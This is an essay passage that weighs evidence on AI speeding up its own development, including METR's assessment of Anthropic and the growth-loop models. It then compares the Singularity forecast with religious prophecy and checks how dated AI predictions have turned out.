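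The technologist Ramez Naam was sceptical that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If models improve on tests without becoming more useful in research, the self-improvement loop is weaker than the capability charts suggest. But Naam had only the information companies had made public, and they used their newest models internally for months before anyone else saw them.

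### Inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an independent count might differ. The index does not measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. Claude also helps with much of the work it does not lead, so the true gain could be larger.

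METR later studied directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

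Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR's own caveats, which are just as important. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models that METR saw rule out that explanation.

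METR also asked staff how much AI helped them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. If research labour had really risen 12-fold and the pace had only doubled, λ would be about 0.28, a sign of severe diminishing returns. But the staff were describing the latest model, while the doubling covers a year. People also judge their own speed badly. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

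METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. This counts against Thorstad's expectation, at least for the near future. But METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI roughly doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. Continuing the trend must also be likely to speed up progress further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its position on whether this threshold had been met. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing how Anthropic tested the model) stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".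 The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale and told investors that it had met the threshold.

Both statements can be true, because Anthropic based its determination on what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, and there is a good reason for it, since an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it has previously failed to notice one until after it occurred. But a forecast is much weaker evidence than a measurement, and Zinner notes that the company did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

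The earlier evidence had been close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

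### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of research once and then run into harder problems, so even a clear doubling would not show that growth will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up while staff, computing power and every other outside input stay fixed.

They start from the growth equation and add the steps by which better algorithms help to find better algorithms. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

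- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort (equal to λ/β when growth is steady)
- the response of research effort to more capable AI
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms

They base the first on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Staff and experimental computing power have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They base the third on Epoch AI's index, on which tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. With a return of 1, research effort must triple each time efficiency triples to keep progress at the same pace. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, or raises it by roughly 15 per cent for each point.

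Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI meets that standard by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies had not shown that the older model made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude. Even if that figure is right, productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point. At that rate, seven points raise research effort about 1.8-fold instead of threefold, and progress slows unless something else makes up the difference.

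This calculation avoids the problem with Thorstad's comparison of transistors and intelligence. Stretching the capability scale would make algorithms seem to matter more and each point seem to matter less, and the two changes would cancel. But the result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and estimates for the whole process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the right figure is tenfold and the inputs have only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1. The requirement then falls to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough.

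Research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would imply a lower return to research and therefore a higher requirement.

The 9 per cent is uncertain too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's researchers typically thought Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and that the average for Mythos Preview was fourfold. He accepts that the gains are rising quickly but doubts their size. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report in May, called for a larger sample and found that the company had counted one missing response as negative. But in the autumn staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported for Mythos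 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would exceed 15 per cent a point if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. However, individual productivity can rise much faster than research effort as a whole, because research needs experiments as well as people.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. They also describe how it could pass the threshold and then stall. If training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one, that process may eventually use so few resources that improving it further hardly helps, because the other accounts for nearly all the resources used. Some processes also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however intelligent the AI improving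 it. The result would be a growth spurt, consistent with Thorstad's view, though for a time it would look just like the start of an explosion.

### Progress bought with spending

Most of the progress on record happened while companies were spending far more each year. The growth equation shows why this makes the evidence ambiguous. In the slowing case, where λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, technology doubles every year for as long as a company triples its research effort annually by hiring people and buying computers. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, technology doubles every year when effort grows by only 54 per cent a year.

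A chart of the technology alone would not distinguish these cases. They would differ once outside sources stopped increasing the effort and AI had to supply the increase. The growth rate would then fall by about 19 per cent with each further doubling of technology in the first case, and rise by about 23 per cent in the second.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power, the simplest explanation, did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But training computing power kept growing at its usual rate throughout, and companies also spend heavily on experiments and on running models for research. METR's finding therefore shows that AI is helping, but not what would happen if these inputs stopped growing.

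The bills are large enough to make that a practical question. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Six months at that rate would cost $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years.

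A believer can reply that spending is part of the feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which buys more computers, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in a fuller version of their model, where it could sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026, so customers were covering its costs at the time. But he also puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. This loop can run only as fast as factories and power stations can be built and investors are willing to fund them, which is far slower than the explosion over hours or days that Bostrom thought possible.

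An experiment could measure the loop more directly. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model about five points weaker, with the same staff and computing power. A third group would use the weaker model with twice the staff and computing power. If the teams with the newest model improved algorithms at least as much as the third group, five points would be worth at least a doubling of research effort, or about 15 per cent a point. The company would also have to publish how fast its algorithms and research inputs had grown, since those figures set the requirement. It would then have to repeat the experiment with later models, because one result would cover only part of the curve.

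Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials of this kind but acknowledge that the trials would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running models for research. They found no public data on spending to run models for research.

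Companies have reasons to keep such figures secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

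## The comparison with religious prophecy

Outsiders have to take part of the forecast on trust as long as companies keep such figures secret. Critics have long complained that believers accept all of it on faith. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", and the journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that it was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Kurzweil answers that he bases his predictions on data on the long exponential growth of computing.

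Critics who compare the Singularity to religious prophecy may mean that the forecast resembles belief in the end of the world, that people hold it for religious reasons, or that believers behave like the followers of a failed prophet. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the books. Testing the second requires studying the believers, and testing the third requires watching how they respond when a predicted date passes.

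### The Rapture and the resurrection

In his 2000 manifesto, Lanier wrote that cybernetic totalism might change human experience more than any religion, ideology or political system had. Ten years later, he compared the beliefs themselves. An excerpt from his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, published as *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, compares the Singularity with the Rapture, the American evangelical belief that God will suddenly take the virtuous to heaven just before hell on Earth begins. Lanier grew up in rural New Mexico, where petrol stations displayed paintings of cars crashing because their drivers had vanished. He found books on the Singularity as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

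Lanier accepted that humanity might become more wonderful than anyone can now describe over thousands or millions of years, but he argued that the difference between sanity and fanaticism lies in the timing. Someone who expects the Rapture soon may neglect poverty and disease, or even welcome wars that seem to hasten it. Similarly, someone who expects the Singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve people. Lanier gave the example of a feature that friends at Microsoft designed to guess when a writer wanted to start an outline. It often guessed wrong and made extra work, and Lanier thought its real function was to promote the idea that computers were coming to understand people. The designers may simply have misjudged what writers wanted.

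He added that the Rapture and the Singularity "can never be verified by the living", because people would either die and continue as software or vanish in an instant. That is true of some versions of the forecast. But engineers would still be alive to examine Good's machine, and Kurzweil expects people to survive the Singularity with computers connected to their brains.

Lanier also argued in online videos that the Singularity was a new religion for geeks. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov, who calls himself Socrates, interviewed him about it in May 2011. In *Jaron Lanier*, Socrates (2011) disagreed with the claim but praised Lanier's arguments about old software.

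The political philosopher John Gray thinks Kurzweil is asking science for what religion used to promise. *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) describes Victorian scholars who looked for messages from the dead and Bolsheviks who expected science to abolish death. One of the Bolsheviks, Leonid Krasin, believed that technology would eventually raise the dead, and he helped to preserve Lenin's corpse. Gray had already argued in *Black Mass* (2007) that communism and other secular movements inherited from Christianity the myth of an event that ends history as we know it. His examples show that intelligent people can mistake such hopes for science. But Gray chose dreams that failed, and technology has fulfilled other ancient dreams, such as flight.

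The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a more detailed comparison in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. She examined the writings of Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, and called their outlook "techno-supernaturalism". The table lists some of the parallels she drew.

| Traditional belief | Counterpart in the forecasts |
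|---|---|
| The soul is the person and can outlive the body | A program is the person and can run on other hardware |
| God raises the dead | Superintelligent machines reconstruct past people and simulate them |
| A spiritual body replaces the physical one | An improved, undying simulated body replaces it (Tipler) |
| Nobody on Earth can understand the bliss of the world to come | Future beings feel a bliss beyond human feelings (Bostrom) |
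| God creates people | People create something close to God by filling the universe with intelligence (Kurzweil) |

Some scholars of religion see important differences. Geraci and Robinson mention Noreen Herzfeld, who granted that digital technology might offer advantages like those religions promise, but found that its advocates' views conflict with most Christian ideas of transcendence.

The parallels are real, but mostly concern life after the Singularity, especially the hope of copying a mind into a computer. Good's 1965 argument does not depend on souls, resurrection or heaven, so a critic could reject everything in the right-hand column and still expect machines to design better machines.

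### Why people believe the forecast

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, the world is divided between good and evil, the faithful feel alienated in it, and God will replace it with a new world where they will live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same structure in what he calls Apocalyptic AI, where computers provide the new world and the new bodies.

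Geraci concludes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that the belief in transcendent machines and mind uploading results from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. Comparing books cannot establish this. Their shared structure makes influence likely, but a writer may borrow a story's structure to present a conclusion he reached another way. A better test would compare AI researchers from Christian and non-Christian backgrounds with equal knowledge of the technology. If both groups expected a Singularity equally often, religious inheritance could not explain much of the belief.

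In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord examined the arguments for the Singularity rather than its cultural history. A fideist believes something on faith, without support from reason or observation. The Bringsjords, later joined by Paul Bello for a chapter in the same collection as Proudfoot's, set out to classify beliefs in events that are important, unseen and far off in time. They mainly compared belief in the Singularity with Christian claims about miracles. They looked for a rationalist case, in which the conclusion follows by strong steps from strong premises, and an empiricist case based on observation. They found neither and concluded that believers are fideists, whether or not the Singularity eventually happens.

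They mainly attacked Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. They described a consistent scenario in which human minds can do infinitely long computations that no ordinary computer can do. In that scenario AI never reaches the human level, so the premise is not certain. Michael Anissimov, who defends the forecast, replied in the same volume that cognitive science offers no good reason to think brains work that way. He was right, and the premise can be probable without being certain. Somebody who gives human-level AI a 70 per cent chance on the available evidence may be wrong, but is not relying on faith.

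A reader in the online thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* objected more simply that people who rely on arguments, even bad ones, are not relying on faith alone. Bringsjord, the reader noted, had acknowledged that believers offer arguments and promised to debunk them. Vinge replied more mildly in the book that forecasts of technology rarely allow either proof or a decisive experiment, so planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind a little fideism in entrepreneurs, because without it the world would have fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

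In the book, Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed a milestone for machines, writing a program to compute a simple function given in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought computers of 2012 could probably do something like it. Language models now do this routinely, which is the kind of empirical evidence that Bringsjord and his co-authors found missing, though it doesn't prove that a Singularity will follow.

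Proudfoot makes a stronger case that Kurzweil relies on faith, though it concerns immortality. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, so a computer that runs the pattern continues the person. Suppose two computers run Ann's pattern after her death. On his theory, both are Ann and therefore the same person, even if one lives online and the other inhabits a robot near a distant star. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made while he was alive would not be him, yet he keeps the theory. Proudfoot points out that Voltaire described faith as belief in what seems false to our understanding.

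Proudfoot also suggests that the forecast may comfort people who fear death. According to terror management theory in psychology, awareness of death would cause debilitating terror if people did not believe in immortality or powerful protectors. She doubts that the Singularity offers much protection, and advises readers to keep paying their life insurance premiums. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen found the terror management explanation plausible but unnecessary, because he thought the forecasters had taken their ideas directly from religion. He described Tipler as a devout Catholic, but admitted that the religious motive was less obvious in Moravec and Bostrom.

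None of this work tested why believers in general hold the forecast. An experimenter could remind half a group of engineers that they will die, as terror management researchers commonly do, and then ask everyone when they expect human-level AI. If the reminded engineers gave earlier dates, fear of death would explain at least part of the belief.

### Festinger's flying-saucer group

Claims about how believers behave when a prediction fails often go back to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group, pretending to believe. In their account, no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group's faith had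 saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Members had to accept that the flood had not come, but some had given up jobs or possessions, so abandoning the belief would have been painful. Converting others eased the discomfort by making the belief seem more credible. Festinger expected believers to seek more converts after a failed prophecy when five conditions were met.

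1. They hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they act.
2. They have committed themselves in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers recognize this.
5. The believers have one another's support.

Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available in early 2025. Kelly (2025) used them in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* to argue that the book misrepresents what happened. According to Kelly, the group had sought converts well before the predicted date. Afterwards Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also fabricated psychic messages and interfered in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. The history website Bunk reports that members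 called him "Brother Henry", and that Kelly found evidence that the researchers briefly broke into Martin's house.

According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the original finding. The claim that Martin recanted also calls for some caution. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, quotes a warning of floods and fires that he dates to 1985 and attributes to "Mrs. Keech", the name Festinger gave her, so she evidently did not give up prophecy for good. But the theory concerned the group, and a leader who carries on after her followers leave is poor evidence for it. Kelly also notes that later researchers generally failed to replicate the result. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Its members kept their beliefs but did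 not try to convert outsiders.

Other accounts of failed prophecy may survive Kelly's criticism. Melton, a historian of religion, argues that groups often decide that the event did happen, but on a spiritual plane. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he did not, some of them concluded that he had begun a new task in heaven. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, suggested that a failed prophecy drives out the doubters, leaving a smaller, more fervent group even though no individual has become more certain. The forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that he relied on Festinger's book for evidence. The effect could still occur in other groups, but other examples are now needed to support it.

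### Postponed dates in AI

AI forecasters often meet some of Festinger's conditions. Many have built careers or companies on the forecast and work among people who share it. But a definition such as "a rupture in the fabric of human history" is too vague for events to refute. Such a vague definition also lets forecasters claim something like Melton's spiritual fulfilment. When Altman said in July 2026 that we were in the Singularity, he could point to real machines, but the world had not become incomprehensible in the way Vinge described.

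Kurzweil does not fit the pattern of postponement, because he has kept to 2029 and 2045 for about two decades and neither year has arrived. Other forecasters have moved their dates, and critics suspect some of choosing a year just within their own lifetimes. But a forecaster can move a date without deceiving herself. Suppose that in 2015 she gave human-level AI about a 6.7 per cent chance of arriving each year. She would have put the probability of its arrival by 2025 at 50 per cent. If it had not arrived by then, she would give the same probability for 2035, even though her yearly estimate had not changed.

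She should, however, become less sure of her yearly estimate. If she had started out thinking the 6.7 per cent model and human-level AI never arriving were equally likely, ten years without it should have lowered her confidence in the model from one half to one third, and twenty years to one fifth. Moving a date is therefore reasonable if she becomes less confident as deadlines pass and also moves dates earlier when progress is faster than expected. If she stayed just as certain after every delay, the comparison with prophecy would be fair.

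### Who has the authority to predict

Religious movements usually have someone whose predictions carry more weight than other people's. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that governments have given AI experts a somewhat similar status. In May 2023, many prominent researchers and executives signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed international measures and cited warnings from the developers themselves. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a divided field as united.

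They accept that experts deserve deference on technical matters, such as whether present methods can use more computing power. But they argue the long-term forecast also depends on three other questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological growth will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't settle these. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists partly to temperament, and said he was "mildly depressed".

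Surveys of experts don't fully solve the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's style of argument and relied on surveys to conclude that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that people who expect human-level AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. They also report that the more recent survey had a response rate of 31 per cent, and that about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. If such respondents had absorbed the Singularity forecast from Vinge and Kurzweil, the survey would repeat that forecast with a probability added.

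Fisher and Severini want governments to consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well. That is sensible for questions about how societies respond to machines, but they underestimate how much of the dispute is measurable. They treat the path of technological growth as beyond scientific proof, yet an experiment on whether better AI speeds up AI research would provide direct evidence about it. They are more convincing when they reserve the phrase "a sort of faith in technology" for believers who claim certainty. Someone who gives the Singularity a 30 per cent chance makes a much weaker claim and needs much less evidence.

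### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

AI companies can build the machines they predict, whereas Martin's followers could do nothing to bring about a flood. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and withdraw their money.

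Sociologists of expectations study how promises shape technology. Harro van Lente, one of the first, described how a promise becomes a requirement. Researchers promise that something will be possible, and funders and companies plan around it. Other researchers then have to work on it to keep up, and their results support new promises. Moore's law worked partly in this way. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps for suppliers showing what the next generation of chips would need and when, and each company tried to meet the schedule because it expected its rivals to.

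The Singularity forecast has also attracted institutions and money. Singularity University opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California, with the agency's support. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in human-level AI reinforces itself through competition, as Vinge had foreseen. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

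The competitors do not need to believe it strongly. If a government sees a 5 per cent chance that a rival's AI will cost it $40 trillion, its expected loss is $2 trillion, and spending hundreds of billions to keep up may seem prudent. This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, even if the probability is small. Unlike a bet on God's existence, the government's spending makes the predicted event more likely.

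But belief in a forecast cannot fulfil it if nobody has found a method. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that would reason and converse, and spent more than 50 billion yen on it. The forecast alarmed the United States and Britain, which started rival programmes. It attracted money and people, but the intelligent machines did not appear. Such disappointment can make funders withdraw, so an excessive forecast may also delay what it predicts.

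Where a forecast does help to fulfil itself, the outcome depends partly on what people choose, which counts against calling it inevitable.

### What a resemblance can prove

The thread *Charlie Stross* began with an essay by the science-fiction writer about Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to resurrect the dead. Stross saw Fedorov's influence in later hopes of transcending the human body. One reader, though fairly unsympathetic to those hopes, called the argument guilt by association. Another replied that the religious roots mattered only if modern believers still shared some of Fedorov's mistakes. Proudfoot likewise acknowledges in a footnote that her explanation based on fear does not show the forecast to be false.

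The history of cosmology shows that a theory can resemble a religious story and still be supported by evidence. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, so it was easy to suspect a religious motive. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. But in 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint glow of microwaves from all over the sky, which the theory could explain far better than Hoyle's alternative.

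A religious motive does affect how much the believers' testimony should count. Suppose you give the forecast a 20 per cent chance before hearing from the experts, and you think they would endorse it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Their endorsement should raise your estimate to 50 per cent. If you learn that hope would lead them to endorse it 70 per cent of the time even if it were false, your estimate should be only about 22 per cent. Learning about their motive removes nearly all the weight of their endorsement, so you have to look at the evidence yourself, but it gives you no reason to go below the 20 per cent you started with.

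The forecast also frightens many of the people who make it, which counts against explaining it as wishful thinking. Yudkowsky began by wanting to hasten the Singularity, but within months of co-founding his institute he started to worry that a superintelligent machine might not be benevolent. Hinton left Google in 2023 over fears about AI. But religions can be frightening too. Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, discusses a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. She observes that openly atheist communities that are hostile to religion can return to religious stories in this way. The forecasters' fear therefore does not weaken the comparison with religion.

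Critics of the forecast may have similar motives for denying it. Anissimov accused Bringsjord and his co-authors of human exceptionalism, the conviction that people have something special no machine could copy, and compared it with the old belief in an immaterial soul. The Fortnightly Review's *The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations* describes Lanier's dispute with Kurzweil as one about what a human being is. It presents Lanier as defending a mysterious consciousness that science cannot know, which sounds at least as religious as anything Good wrote. Lanier admitted that he excluded computers from his circle of empathy on faith.

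A critic can also trust curves too much. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. By the time they wrote, the American figure was around 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his estimate notional, and the error does not refute his view of the Singularity, but it is a good reason to check a sceptic's evidence as closely as a believer's.

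## How the dated predictions have turned out

In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 his prediction had clearly failed. Few statements about the Singularity, whether from believers or critics, are so easy to check. To judge both sides by the same standard, we need to know what each person predicted, by what date, and what would show that it had come true. If that date hasn't arrived, the prediction is unresolved, however likely or unlikely it looks today.

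| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | What would confirm it | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon (1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Machines capable of every job | Wrong |
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | End of 2000 | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | Did not happen |
| Moravec (1988) | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers | 2010 | A machine with a person's general abilities | Wrong |
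| Moravec (1998) | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | 2040 and 2050 | The same, then a machine well above it | Open |
| Vinge (1993) | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Not stated | Probably wrong |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | A mind, machine or enhanced, greater than any person's | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI | 2029 | A pass in a demanding Turing test | Open |
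| Kurzweil (2005) | The Singularity | 2045 | People multiply their intelligence by merging with computers | Open |

All the forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. *The End Is A.I*, a sceptical 2014 article in Popular Science, cites two more. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, estimated that human-level AI was three to eight years away, though he later disputed the quotation.

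Good deserves slightly more credit than Simon because he gave only a probability. Events called 55 per cent likely should fail to happen 45 times in a hundred, so one failure does not show that he judged badly.

Moravec's first forecast is more informative because half of it came true. He had estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, well ahead of his date, but showed no sign of human-level intelligence. Either his estimate was too low or, as Lanier had been arguing, speed was not enough. Moravec had already raised the estimate tenfold in 1998 and moved his date for human-level AI to 2040.

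Vinge's paper is usually remembered for the range from 2005 to 2030, but it opens with the claim that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody can check whether the computers of 2023 were powerful enough and only the right program was missing, as a defender could argue. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast read that generously.

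### How Kurzweil marks himself

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in detail. He later counted 147 predictions in the description and reported that 115 were entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, a combined 86 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers mark the same predictions. They rated a little over 40 per cent true or weakly true, and slightly more false or weakly false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book as one of five case studies. When volunteers later marked Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they rated only about a quarter true or weakly true.

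The two assessments differ partly because Kurzweil counts predictions that came true a year or two late as "essentially correct". Some of the wording is also ambiguous, since a technology that is "in use" may be in one laboratory or in every home. Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers also divided the text differently, and the volunteers marked 172 statements. But some predictions were wrong on any reading, such as Kurzweil's that people in 2009 would create most text by dictating it to a computer.

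Independent graders can be lenient too. One, on an online forum, counted a prediction for 2009 as correct even though the technology appeared soon after that year, because Kurzweil seemed to have squeezed a lot of expectations into a ten-year format. A reader objected that when nearly everyone expects an invention, only the timing of the prediction is impressive.

The volunteers' figure is more believable, since they had no reputation at stake. It is still hard to say whether 40 per cent is good, because that depends on how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can score 100 per cent by predicting that people will still own telephones, and someone who gets two in five surprising predictions right may be well worth listening to. Most of the items also concern gadgets, schools and business, so neither score is much help in judging the predictions for 2029 or 2045.

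### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says the years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

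Kevin Kelly, the critic of Kurzweil's chart, revived the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). The point, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive. Kelly proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about technology set dates no later than this. He and a researcher collected predictions of the Singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100.

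Kelly's finding is much weaker than what Maes reported. She found that predicted dates bunched at the end of the forecaster's life, whereas he counted any date before the forecaster's death. He assumed that forecasters would live to 100, which gives a 40-year-old another 60 years, and many predictions on any subject would fall within 60 years. Even so, half of the predictions in his sample did not fall within the forecaster's assumed lifetime.

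Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer if several experts replied. He treated forecasts of slightly weaker or stronger machines as forecasts of human-level AI, since the two kinds were about equally common.

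The predictor's expected date of death could be estimated for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected death, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range, so the predictions hardly cluster there.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on a later version of the data. If people date human-level AI to the end of their own lives, older people should expect it much sooner. The correlation between age and expected waiting time was −0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts adds that the law may still hold for mind uploading, which, unlike human-level AI by itself, could save a person from death. Maes had asked about uploading, so her result and these tests may both be right.

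The forecasters in the table fit the law loosely at best. Simon was 69 at his deadline. Moravec was 62 at his first and would be 92 at his later one for human-level AI. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so whether he expects to live to see the Singularity depends on the supplements he takes. Vinge would have been about 86 in 2030, but he died in 2024.

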